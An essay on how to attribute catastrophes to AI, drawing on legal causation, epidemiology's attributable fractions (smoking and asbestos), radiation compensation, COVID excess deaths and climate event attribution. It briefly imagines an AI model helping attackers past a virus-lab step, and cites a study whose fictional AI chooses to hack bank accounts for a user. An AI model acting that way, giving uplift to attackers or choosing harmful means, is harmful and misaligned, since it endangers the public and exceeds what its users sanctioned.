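# Attributing a Catastrophe to AI When AI Is Involved in Everything

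## The problem and the basic causal tests

Causal attribution means deciding which causes an event had and how much of it each one explains. Epidemiologists do it for diseases, climate scientists for heatwaves and courts for car crashes. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes attribution harder because laboratories, armies, banks and newspapers all use it. Almost any future disaster or success will therefore have some AI in its history.

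In an imagined epidemic, a small group sets out to grow and release a dangerous virus, gets stuck on a laboratory step, and gets past it with help from an AI model. The virus spreads. On social media, AI systems choose which posts people see, and many people see posts telling them to skip masks and take a useless pill. Meanwhile, vaccine researchers use AI tools to finish their work four months early. The epidemic kills 200,000 people. The problem is deciding whether AI caused those deaths.

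Companies already plan for parts of this story. OpenAI turned on its biological safeguards for one product as a precaution, though it said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), it acknowledged that the capabilities that help scientists develop therapies have implications for biological security.

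Asking whether this epidemic was "AI-caused" combines three questions, so a plain yes or no would be useless. Would the people who died be alive without AI? How much does AI raise the risk of epidemics like this one? And who should be held responsible for the deaths: the attackers, the company that built the model, the social media platform, or someone else?

The answers can easily disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes an old American case in which a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree was falling there. At the proper speed the train would have escaped, so the speeding made the difference. But speeding does not make trees more likely to hit trains (a still faster train would also have escaped), and courts generally refuse to hold anyone liable for such a coincidence. The opposite can also happen. If the attackers had a trained virologist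 who would have solved the laboratory problem within a week, the AI model made little or no difference to this attack. It may still make such attacks more common, since most groups have no virologist.

### But-for causes and contributing causes

A but-for cause is something without which the event would not have happened. To test for one, we imagine removing it while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the event still happens. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights Title VII Disparate Treatment "Because of" Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, gives the example of a crash in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. If both mistakes were necessary for the crash, each is a but-for cause, and neither has to be the only cause or even the main one.

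The but-for test counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the oxygen over England, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity among the things that were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. AI is becoming a background condition like the oxygen. Once hospitals, ports and newsrooms all depend on it, removing it would change nearly everything that happens afterward, including where people were on the day a virus escaped. The test will then give a yes for almost any catastrophe, so the result will be of little use.

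Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts also count something as a cause if the harm would have come later without it. On that reading, a model that only brought the attack forward by a month still counts as a cause.

In other cases the test is too strict. Two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, join and burn it down. Take away either fire and the house still burns, so neither is a but-for cause, and apparently nothing burned the house. Courts have consistently rejected that conclusion. The event was over-determined: it had more than one cause that would have been enough. One repair is to count a fire if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to burn the house, whether or not a second such set was also present. This comes close to the everyday idea of a contributing cause, meaning one of several things that together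 produced the event, whether or not the event needed it. (If the first fire had finished the job before the second arrived, the second would have contributed nothing.)

Over-determination is unusually likely with AI models because one can often stand in for another. If the attackers could have got the same advice from any of five chatbots, no single chatbot was a but-for cause of the attack, and each of the five companies can argue that the other four chatbots would have given the same advice. But if none of the five had been available, the attack might well have failed.

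### Choosing the cause that counts

People often pick out one or a few of an event's many contributing causes as "the" cause. Philosophers call this cause selection. The principal cause is the one people judge to matter most. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that courts select causes on the same principles as everybody else, as Lipton (1992) recounts in *Causation Outside the Law*.

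Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge causation when one possible cause is an AI system. British and American participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system together hack bank accounts, then rated each as a cause from 0 to 100. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, participants rated the AI about 80 and the user 51. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user 82 and the AI 62. Participants therefore tended to give the higher rating to whoever chose the harmful means.

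In the version where the user ordered the hacking, participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without the user, and how likely without the AI. The averages were almost the same, 24 and 22 out of 100. They thought the theft needed both about equally, but they still picked the user. The human also scored higher when the roles were swapped. When the AI gave the order and a person carried it out, the person scored 83 and the AI 57. These are quick reactions to a fictional bank theft from people who earned less than a pound for the task, and a jury that has heard weeks of evidence may judge differently. But they suggest that a public argument over whether "AI did it" will depend much more on who seems to have chosen the harm than on what would have happened otherwise.

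Courts also require a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm, in time or in the chain of events, for the law to hold somebody responsible for it. A Texas road accident shows how much this requirement can exclude. In December 2014 a driver lost control of a pickup truck on an icy interstate. The truck crossed a 42-foot grass median in about two seconds and hit an 18-wheeler coming the other way. One child died and three other members of the family were severely injured. The 18-wheeler had been going about 50 miles per hour, below the speed limit, on a road where the first responders kept to 10 or 15. According to the evidence at trial, the two would not have collided if it had been going 15.

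In 2025 the Supreme Court of Texas threw out an award of nearly $90 million in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake*, a case about a collision between a pickup and an 18-wheeler. The jury had put 70% of the responsibility on other employees of the trucking company, 14% on the driver of the 18-wheeler and 16% on the driver of the pickup. On the same facts, the court's ruling moved all of it to the pickup driver. The majority was willing to assume that the trucker's negligence was a but-for cause, but held that the pickup's loss of control was the sole proximate cause, because the trucker's speed had merely put the 18-wheeler in the wrong place at the wrong moment. The court observed that driving at 100 miles per hour would also have avoided the collision. Three justices dissented in part.

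The attackers in the imagined epidemic are in an even worse position than the pickup driver because they meant to do harm. English and American courts usually hold that a later person's free and deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation back to anyone who acted earlier. A developer could therefore be a but-for cause of every death without being a proximate cause of any. The law has further trouble when there are thousands of contributors, as in *Lliuya v. RWE*, a Peruvian farmer's climate suit against a German power company.

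### Compared with what?

Each of these tests compares the actual world with a baseline, an imagined world without the cause. The choice of baseline often settles the answer before anyone applies a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for want of one. The baseline could be a world where the life preserver is hanging on its hook, or one where heavy seas have already wrecked it.

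Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, made a similar complaint about estimates of deaths due to obesity. The number of lives saved by eliminating obesity depends on how it is eliminated. Better diets, mass liposuction, and a catastrophe that left everyone thin would each affect mortality differently. She argued that an estimate of preventable deaths has no clear meaning without a specified intervention.

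The attributable fraction is the share of an event's risk that would vanish without the cause. It equals 1 − p0/p1, where p1 is the probability of the event with the cause present and p0 is its probability in the baseline world, with the cause absent. Climate scientists call this the "fraction of attributable risk", as in *DADA* (2015), a paper on attributing extreme weather.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people in the next ten years is 3%, and that it would have been 1% if AI had stayed as it was in 2020. The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.03, or about 67%. Now keep p1 where it is and change only the baseline:

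| Baseline | p0 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 1.5% | 50% |
| AI as of 2020 | 1% | 67% |
| AI with better safeguards | 2.4% | 20% |

"No AI at all" gives a smaller fraction than "AI as of 2020" because, in this example, it also removes older software that health agencies used to spot outbreaks. "AI with better safeguards" gives the smallest fraction because it leaves most of the AI in place. None of the three is wrong. A historian of technology might want the 2020 row, but a regulator or a court would do better with the safeguards row, because a company could have provided better safeguards.

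Defining the cause too loosely can inflate the share of harm attributed to it. Levine points out that one could report an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer by treating "being over 15" as the risk factor. Defining the cause as "any use of AI anywhere in the chain" is approaching the same result.

The probability of necessity is the chance that an event that occurred with the cause present would not have occurred without it. Here, it is the chance that AI was necessary for an epidemic that has already happened. The 67% equals this probability only under certain assumptions, and Höfler calls it a common fallacy to treat the two as the same. One assumption is that the cause never prevents the event. If AI also stops some epidemics, that assumption fails, and the 67% is at best a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

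*On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2025) uses a companion measure, the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where both were absent. With the 2020 baseline and the same assumptions, it is (0.03 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 2%. AI would probably have been necessary for the epidemic but far from sufficient. Li and Castro-Camilo also note that nobody can observe the same world both with and without the cause, so climate scientists generally estimate p1 and p0 from simulations. Bioterrorism has no simulator of comparable quality, and the inputs are mostly expert judgment.

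AI companies also have to pick baselines. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI measures the biological help a model gives novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same baseline but also has a clause on "marginal risk". Under this clause, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, the baseline risk in the world goes up, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It may do so only if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

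Both baselines are defensible. The fixed one measures what AI as a whole has added since 2021, while the moving one measures what one more model adds when many are already available. As in the example of the five chatbots, the amount each model adds can be close to zero for every model on the market even when the total is large.

### Direct source or risk factor

In the imagined epidemic, a virus kills people. AI made the virus easier to produce and the outbreak harder to control, which is different from an AI system itself trying to kill or disempower people. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) draws this distinction using a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. A direct source of catastrophe can cause the disaster itself, while a risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without itself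 being a catastrophe of that kind. The paper's standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push governments to use or develop weapons that would.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten, treating AI as a direct source. Estimating AI's whole contribution also requires adding its effect on the risk of war, pandemics and other catastrophes, without counting the same catastrophe twice. Forecasters have had to define in writing which catastrophes count as caused by AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, used a one-year but-for rule for extinction by AI.

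Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to another common way of sorting AI risks, which divided them into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in the causal chain and away from the earlier steps. Their historical example is the First World War, to which railways may have contributed even though nobody misused them and they ran as intended. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to start the war and widen it.

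If AI helps one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing its ability to strike back and, in a crisis, may escalate first. The fighting that follows need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe maintain that it would still be correct to say that AI had raised the risk of nuclear war.

They call causes of this kind structural, and a but-for test that changes one person's behavior at a time is poorly suited to them. They argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same whichever single person had behaved better. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This is over-determination on a large scale, because there are many possible triggers. A useful baseline therefore has to change many people's incentives at once, which is far harder to describe than a world in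 which a particular chatbot refused to answer.

OpenAI's 2025 framework still uses the older division, with some safeguards against malicious users and others against misaligned models. It describes these as two of the main ways harm can come about. The bad medical advice in the imagined epidemic fits neither category, because the people who posted it may have believed it and the ranking system worked as designed.

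Even an apparent accident can have a structural cause. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

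However, the label "structural" can sound as if no particular person or organization did wrong. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, and noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them. The label could obscure responsibility in the Uber case, where the pressure was real but somebody still turned off the brake.

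## Smoking, asbestos and radiation: causes whose shares add up to more than 100%

Most diseases have several causes, so epidemiologists ran into the problem of dividing up responsibility long before anyone worried about AI. Their standard example is lung cancer in men who both smoked and worked with asbestos. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published death rates for American insulation workers with at least 20 years of asbestos exposure, and compared them with blue-collar men in a large American Cancer Society study. VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates*, a university teaching page, reprints the rounded figures, in lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year:

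| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke | 11 | 58 |
| Smoked | 123 | 602 |

*Interaction Between Tobacco Smoking and Occupational Exposures* (Steenland and Thun, 1986) gives slightly lower rates for the two groups of smokers, 120 and 590, which makes almost no difference to what follows.

The insulators who smoked had a death rate of 602. If they had never smoked, their rate would have been 58, so smoking accounts for 544 of the 602 deaths, or 90%. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so asbestos accounts for 479 of the 602, or 80%, and the two shares add up to 170%.

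The arithmetic is fine. It helps to break the 602 into parts:

| Part of the rate | Deaths per 100,000 | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 11 | No | No |
| Added by asbestos without smoking | 47 | No | Yes |
| Added by smoking without asbestos | 112 | Yes | No |
| Added only when both are present | 432 | Yes | Yes |

The 432 deaths that needed both exposures are counted in both percentages. They are 72% of the total, so counting them only once reduces the sum from 170% to 98%, the share of deaths that removing both exposures would prevent. If the two risks had been additive, the death rate for men with both exposures would have been 170 instead of 602, and the two shares would have added up to 94%, with the background rate making up the rest.

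The 90% estimate for smoking is much less certain than the 80% estimate for asbestos. Steenland and Thun note that the rate for insulators who did not smoke is based on only four deaths. Given the confidence interval for that rate, smoking's share could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. The rate for insulators who smoked is based on 268 deaths, so asbestos's share stays within a few percentage points of 80%.

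### What later studies found

*Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer* (Markowitz et al., 2013) followed 2,377 North American insulators until 2008, by which time 339 had died of lung cancer. It separated out those with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos. Compared with nonsmokers who had never worked with asbestos, lung cancer mortality was 10.3 times as high for smokers who had never worked with it and 3.6 times as high for nonsmoking insulators without asbestosis. For insulators without asbestosis who smoked, it was 14.4 times as high, close to what adding the two risks would give. For insulators with asbestosis, it was 7.4 times as high among nonsmokers and 36.8 times as high among smokers, and the figure for smokers is far higher than adding the risks would give.

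*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, reached pooled odds ratios of 1.70 for asbestos alone, 5.65 for smoking alone and 8.70 for both. The same calculation as before then gives these shares for people with both exposures:

| Group | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulators in the 1979 study | 90% | 80% | 170% |
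| Markowitz and colleagues, no asbestosis | 75% | 28% | 103% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, asbestosis | 80% | 72% | 152% |
| Meta-analysis | 80% | 35% | about 115% |

*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) questions the 28%. It notes that 1.3% of the men whose X-rays showed no asbestosis at the start later died of the disease. It gives more weight to a British study of asbestos workers and to a pooled analysis of 14 studies with 17,705 cases, in which the risks from smoking and asbestos roughly multiplied in men.

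Part of this dispute is over what "interaction" means. Steenland and Thun explain that statisticians say interaction is absent when the data fit the model they started from. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports no multiplicative interaction among British asbestos workers, while Klebe and colleagues say that British data confirm one. Both seem to mean that the risks from smoking and asbestos multiply.

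Even after decades of follow-up, estimates of asbestos's share of these deaths range from 28% to 80%, depending on the men and the study. Any single figure for AI's share of a future epidemic would rest on far less evidence.

Markowitz and colleagues also found that insulators' lung cancer mortality halved within ten years of quitting smoking and took about 30 years to converge with that of men who had never smoked. The 90% therefore assumes that the men never started smoking, and getting them to quit would have prevented fewer deaths. Similarly, withdrawing an AI model would prevent less harm than never releasing it, because people would keep what they had already learned from it.

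### Complete sets of causes

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that explains the double counting. In his model, every case of a disease results from a set of component causes. No component is enough alone, but the disease follows once the set is complete. Two people can get the same disease from different sets. One man's set might contain smoking, asbestos and some inherited weakness, while another's contains smoking and other causes that nobody has identified. The model is similar to the solution to the problem of the two house fires in the previous section.

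A case counts toward every component in its set, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit. If removing any one of ten components would stop an attack, each has a share of 100% and the total is 1,000%. Suppose the attackers in the imagined epidemic needed both a chatbot's laboratory advice and a supplier who shipped genetic material without checking the order. "AI caused 100% of these deaths" and "careless screening caused 100% of these deaths" would both be true, because a high share for AI does not reduce any other share.

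Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, also conclude from the model that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the causes it acts with. In the 1979 figures, asbestos adds 47 deaths per 100,000 among men who do not smoke and 479 among men who do. The same asbestos exposure would add about 133 on average in a workforce where one man in five smokes, and about 393 where four in five do.

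The inherited disorder phenylketonuria is an extreme example. The gene responsible can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. If everybody ate a diet low in phenylalanine, the gene's attributable fraction would approach zero.

For AI, this means that no experiment on a model alone can measure its share of the risk of an epidemic, because that share could rise or fall while the model stayed the same. A chatbot that gives good laboratory advice adds little risk where nobody has the motive, money and equipment to use it, but a lot where several groups lack only that advice.

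### When the exposure only brings the disease forward

The attributable fraction has a deeper problem when applied to one person. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Of these soldiers, 24 get leukemia over the next 20 years, compared with 18 who would have without the test. The excess is six cases, so the attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

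The probability that radiation caused a given soldier's leukemia depends on how the radiation acted. If it produced damaging mutations in six men and left everyone else alone, the probability is 25% for each of the 24 sick soldiers. But suppose instead that it aged everybody's bone marrow by five years, so that each man who was going to get leukemia got it five years early. The six excess cases would then be men who fell ill in the last five years of the study and would otherwise have fallen ill after it ended. The other 18 would still have fallen ill during the study, but five years later. In this case the radiation harmed all 24, and the probability that it contributed to any given soldier's disease is 100%.

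Both stories give 24 cases against an expected 18. A larger study would estimate the 25% more precisely but would not help us tell the stories apart. That requires knowing how radiation leads to leukemia, which we often don't know.

The attributable fraction counts people for whom the exposure was a but-for cause of being ill by a certain date. It misses people for whom the exposure was a contributing cause, making them ill sooner when they would have been ill by that date anyway. If the exposure never protects anyone, the true share of people it harmed is therefore at least as large as the attributable fraction.

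The cutoff date for counting deaths can also matter more than everything else. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which then killed everyone who showed symptoms. If we count deaths within 120 years of infection, the excess is zero, because all of them would have died by then anyway.

The deadline in a forecasting question about AI can determine whether AI affects the answer. Suppose AI brings an engineered epidemic forward from 2038 to 2029. This changes the answer from no to yes if the question covers epidemics before 2030, but makes no difference if the question runs to 2040, since the answer is yes either way. A question about the date of the first such epidemic would capture the nine-year difference.

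Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring years of healthy life lost. This is possible for a group if there is a good comparison group, but for a person who fell ill at a particular age it again requires strong assumptions about biology.

### Doubling of risk in court

American courts nonetheless needed a rule, and many used a doubling of risk as the threshold for causation. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/2, or 50%, so any larger increase seems to meet that standard. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list on a lawyer's blog, includes an early statement of the rule from *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Tortini's *Relative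 Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) recounts the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, in which Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that plaintiffs relying on epidemiology alone needed "at least a two-fold increase" in the disease. He added that a government agency may regulate a substance on much weaker evidence.

Greenland was still objecting a decade after his paper with Robins. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), he wrote that one of the most common errors of expert witnesses was to equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation without qualification. He complained that judges and legislators had built this error into precedents and statutes. Some appeals courts also objected. In 1999, the Third Circuit rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three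 Mile Island nuclear accident.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, lists earlier onset of disease as a situation where the rule fails. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this because epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure. That helps if the excess is concentrated in a few years, but an older example from Greenland and Robins shows that it doesn't work in general. In their example, a population has a constant death rate, and an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone exposed. The exposed then die at exactly twice the normal rate in every period, however short. The formula gives a 50% probability that the exposure caused any given death, although it shortened every exposed person's life.

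The rule is much sounder for showing that an exposure contributed to a disease than for showing that it didn't. If a good study finds that the risk over a fixed period more than doubled, and the exposure protects nobody, then the exposure probably contributed to a typical plaintiff's disease. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the exposure probably didn't contribute. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and that data equally compatible with a 25% and a 100% probability of causation prove nothing either way. That is a good reason for the plaintiff to lose, but it doesn't show that the probability is 25%.

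This can decide whether an insulator who smoked wins his case. In the 1979 figures, asbestos multiplied a smoker's risk by 4.9, which is easily enough for him to win. In the figures of Markowitz and colleagues, it multiplied the risk of a smoker without asbestosis by only 1.4, so he would lose. Klebe and colleagues hold that any asbestos exposure contributes to the cancer, even in a heavy smoker, and on that view he would win.

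Under the same rule, an AI developer could win or lose depending on the baseline. In the previous section's invented figures, AI tripled the risk of a large epidemic compared with the AI of 2020, but multiplied it by only 1.25 compared with AI that had better safeguards.

### Compensating nuclear weapons workers

The United States uses a more generous version of the rule for people who built its nuclear weapons and later developed cancer. *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (Federal Register, 2002) defines the probability of causation as the percentage of cases in an exposed group that the hazard caused. The scheme uses this group figure as the probability for an individual, a step Greenland had criticized three years earlier.

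A worker qualifies if his cancer was "at least as likely as not" related to his radiation dose at work, meaning a probability of 50% or more. US federal regulations (eCFR) require officials to use the upper 99 percent credibility limit for this test, rather than the best estimate. Officials calculate a range for the probability of causation that reflects the uncertainty about the dose and its effects, and pay if the 99th percentile of that range reaches 50%.

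As a hypothetical example, suppose radiation most likely raised a worker's risk of his cancer by 20%. His probability of causation is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, so he would lose in an ordinary court. But a compensation program that uses the 99th percentile of the risk estimate would pay him if the uncertainty is wide enough for that percentile to correspond to a doubling of the risk.

As a result, the government bears most of the uncertainty. A worker whose dose is poorly documented tends to have a wider range, which makes it easier for him to qualify. Using a high percentile doesn't solve the problem Greenland and Robins identified, which would remain even if doses and risk estimates were known exactly. It does favor the claimant, though, as correcting the error they identified usually would.

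Lawmakers could apply the same idea to AI. If a company kept no records of what its model told the attackers, a rule based on a high percentile would count the resulting uncertainty against the company, whereas an ordinary burden of proof counts it against the victims. But the company would also pay for many harms that its model played no part in, which a government fund can afford more easily than a private firm can.

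### Counting a toll without judging single deaths

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians did not have to determine what killed each person. They counted deaths from all causes and subtracted the number expected in normal times. The difference, called excess mortality, does not depend on testing or on how doctors fill in death certificates, both of which varied greatly between countries.

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 (uncertainty range 13.23 to 16.58 million). Governments had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for those years. Any method based on individual diagnoses would have missed well over half of the toll.

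The excess is a net figure for the whole crisis. It includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, for example through milder flu seasons. In some months some countries had fewer deaths than expected. The excess can also include deaths from unrelated events, such as the 2020 war in Armenia. The timing problem affects it too. If the virus killed a frail man in March 2020 who would otherwise have died in November 2021, the excess is one higher in the first month and one lower in the second, so the two-year total does not count his death.

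An estimate of excess deaths depends on the expected number of deaths, which nobody can observe. For most countries, Msemburi and colleagues projected it from deaths in 2015 to 2019. Their standard method gave 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, but they later found that an adjustment for supposedly incomplete records had created an artificial dip in 2019, which their flexible trend line had followed downward. With unadjusted records and a straight trend line, the excess fell to 122,000, although the number of Germans who died during the pandemic had not changed. The same kind of correction raised Sweden's figure from 11,300 to 13,400.

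Germany and Sweden have excellent death records, but only 100 of the 194 WHO member states had usable monthly death counts for the pandemic, including just six of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. The figures for the rest were estimated with statistical models. India's estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, almost a third of the world total, came from data for 17 of its 36 states and territories, and the true number could plausibly be as low as 3.31 million or as high as 6.45 million. A rival study, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined six models of expected deaths to guard against a bad baseline, giving more weight to those that better predicted deaths they had not been fitted to.

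### What it would take for AI

A similar count for AI would start with complete records of harms, whether or not AI was involved, such as all laboratory infections, bank failures or fraud losses. Records of "AI incidents" would be inadequate, as reported COVID-19 deaths were, because both depend on somebody noticing the cause and recording it.

A baseline for AI would be harder to estimate than the WHO's baseline for COVID-19. The pandemic arrived within a few months, after years of ordinary mortality data. AI has spread gradually, along with many other changes, and the longer it is in wide use, the harder it is to estimate what would have happened without it. The WHO team could also check its reasoning against places such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, where the virus spread little during the period and excess deaths stayed low. There are few such places for AI. The closest are countries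 or industries that adopted it late, and they differ from early adopters in many other ways.

Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to measure their risk by counting them. At a risk of 3% per decade, the imagined kind of epidemic would happen about once every 330 years, so no one could tell by waiting whether the risk was 3% or 1%. Researchers would have to count smaller, more frequent events that lead toward a catastrophe, such as failed attempts to obtain a pathogen, and then estimate how often those events result in one.

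They would also need a measure of exposure, something like a dose. Steenland and Thun could separate smoking from asbestos because the original researchers had mailed the insulators a questionnaire about their smoking. The AI equivalent would be records of who used which model and for what, and data on the other components, such as how many groups have a laboratory and want to do harm. Even a perfect count would give only AI's net effect. In the imagined epidemic, AI helped the attackers but also brought the vaccine forward by four months. If the faster vaccine saved more people than the attack killed, the number of excess deaths attributable to AI would be negative.

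For a single catastrophe, however, investigators may have better evidence of the cause than cancer doctors do. Klebe and colleagues report that no microscopic or genetic feature of a lung tumor reliably shows whether asbestos helped cause it. An attack carried out with AI help could leave chat logs. Investigators could find the step where the attackers got stuck, read the model's response, and have people of similar skill try the same step without the model.

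## The Russian heatwave of 2010: one event, two answers

Climate scientists borrowed the attributable fraction from epidemiology and applied it to single disasters such as floods and heatwaves, which they call event attribution. One of the field's best-known disputes is about the heatwave that hit western Russia from July to mid-August 2010, with temperatures more than 5°C above normal. Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) report in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that 55,000 people died, the year's crop production fell by a quarter, and the losses came to more than $15 billion. In 2011 one team concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural, and another concluded that the July heat record would probably not have been set without a warming climate.

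### Mainly natural, or 80% due to warming

Nobody disputes that the immediate cause was an area of high pressure that stayed over the region for weeks, drawing in hot air from the south and keeping clouds away. Meteorologists call this a blocking pattern, and many earlier Russian heatwaves had one too.

Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, investigated whether anyone could have predicted the heatwave. They found no rise in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009. They then ran two climate models 50 times each with the ocean temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide levels of July 2010, and 50 times each with average conditions from 1971 to 2000. On average, the 2010 conditions made little difference. Some individual runs produced a similar blocking pattern and similar heat, but only through the models' random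 weather. The team concluded that the heatwave was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability", but acknowledged that 50 runs were too few to show whether the most extreme temperatures had become more likely.

Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, asked how often Moscow should expect a new July heat record. They separated the city's July temperatures since 1880 into a slow trend and random variation from year to year. Then they generated 100,000 artificial histories by adding new random variation to the same trend, and counted the new records in the last decade of each. They found five times as many as in a climate with no trend. Four out of five records were therefore due to the trend, which gives an 80% probability that the 2010 record would not have happened without the warming.

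The two teams also disagreed about whether Moscow's Julys had warmed. Rahmstorf and Coumou defended their warming trend in a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011). Cities are warmer than the countryside, so standard temperature datasets subtract an estimate of this effect. NASA's data for the Moscow area subtracted 1.8°C of warming from every month of the year, although the city's extra heat occurs mostly in winter. The correction turned a strong July warming into a slight cooling. Satellite data, which don't depend on thermometers in the city, showed that a large region around Moscow had warmed by 1.4°C in July between 1979 and 2009.

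Rahmstorf and Coumou seem to have the stronger case here. But that doesn't show that Dole and colleagues were wrong about the heatwave, because 1.4°C is still much less than 5°C.

### Size and frequency

Otto and colleagues showed that both conclusions could be true. They used about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s and 1,200 of the 2000s, from a climate model that members of the public ran on their home computers. A heatwave as severe as that of 2010 came once every 99 years in the 1960s climate and once every 33 years in the 2000s climate.

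They also compared heatwaves of equal rarity. The kind that comes once in 33 years was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Warming therefore explains about 1°C of a heatwave that was more than 5°C above normal, and most of its size was natural. But warming tripled the frequency of such heatwaves, so it accounts for two-thirds of the risk.

A bell curve shows how a small shift can have such a large effect. If average July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.25°C, the chance of a July at least 5.2°C above the mean is about 1%. If the whole curve moves up by 1°C, the chance of reaching that same temperature rises to about 3%.

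Which number is the better answer depends on the question. A hospital planner who wants to know how often wards will overflow needs the frequency, while someone asking how much cooler Moscow would have been that July needs the size. "How much of this was due to AI?" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be about the number of epidemics or the number of deaths in each.

### How event attribution works

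The method dates from *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004). *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave* calls it the first formal event attribution study. Stott, Stone and Allen first defined the event as a summer with an average temperature, over a large part of Europe, at least 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean. Only 2003 had passed this level since records began in 1851.

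Next they used a climate model to estimate how often such summers occur with and without human influence on the climate, then compared the two probabilities. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the average estimate of the attributable fraction as 0.75, meaning that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. Stott and colleagues were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

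They did not conclude that human influence had caused the heatwave. They called this an "ill-posed question" (quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004), because almost any such weather might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate. Attribution researchers have remained cautious. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, write that event attribution estimates changes in the likelihood and severity of certain classes of events, and does not say that climate change "caused" a particular one.

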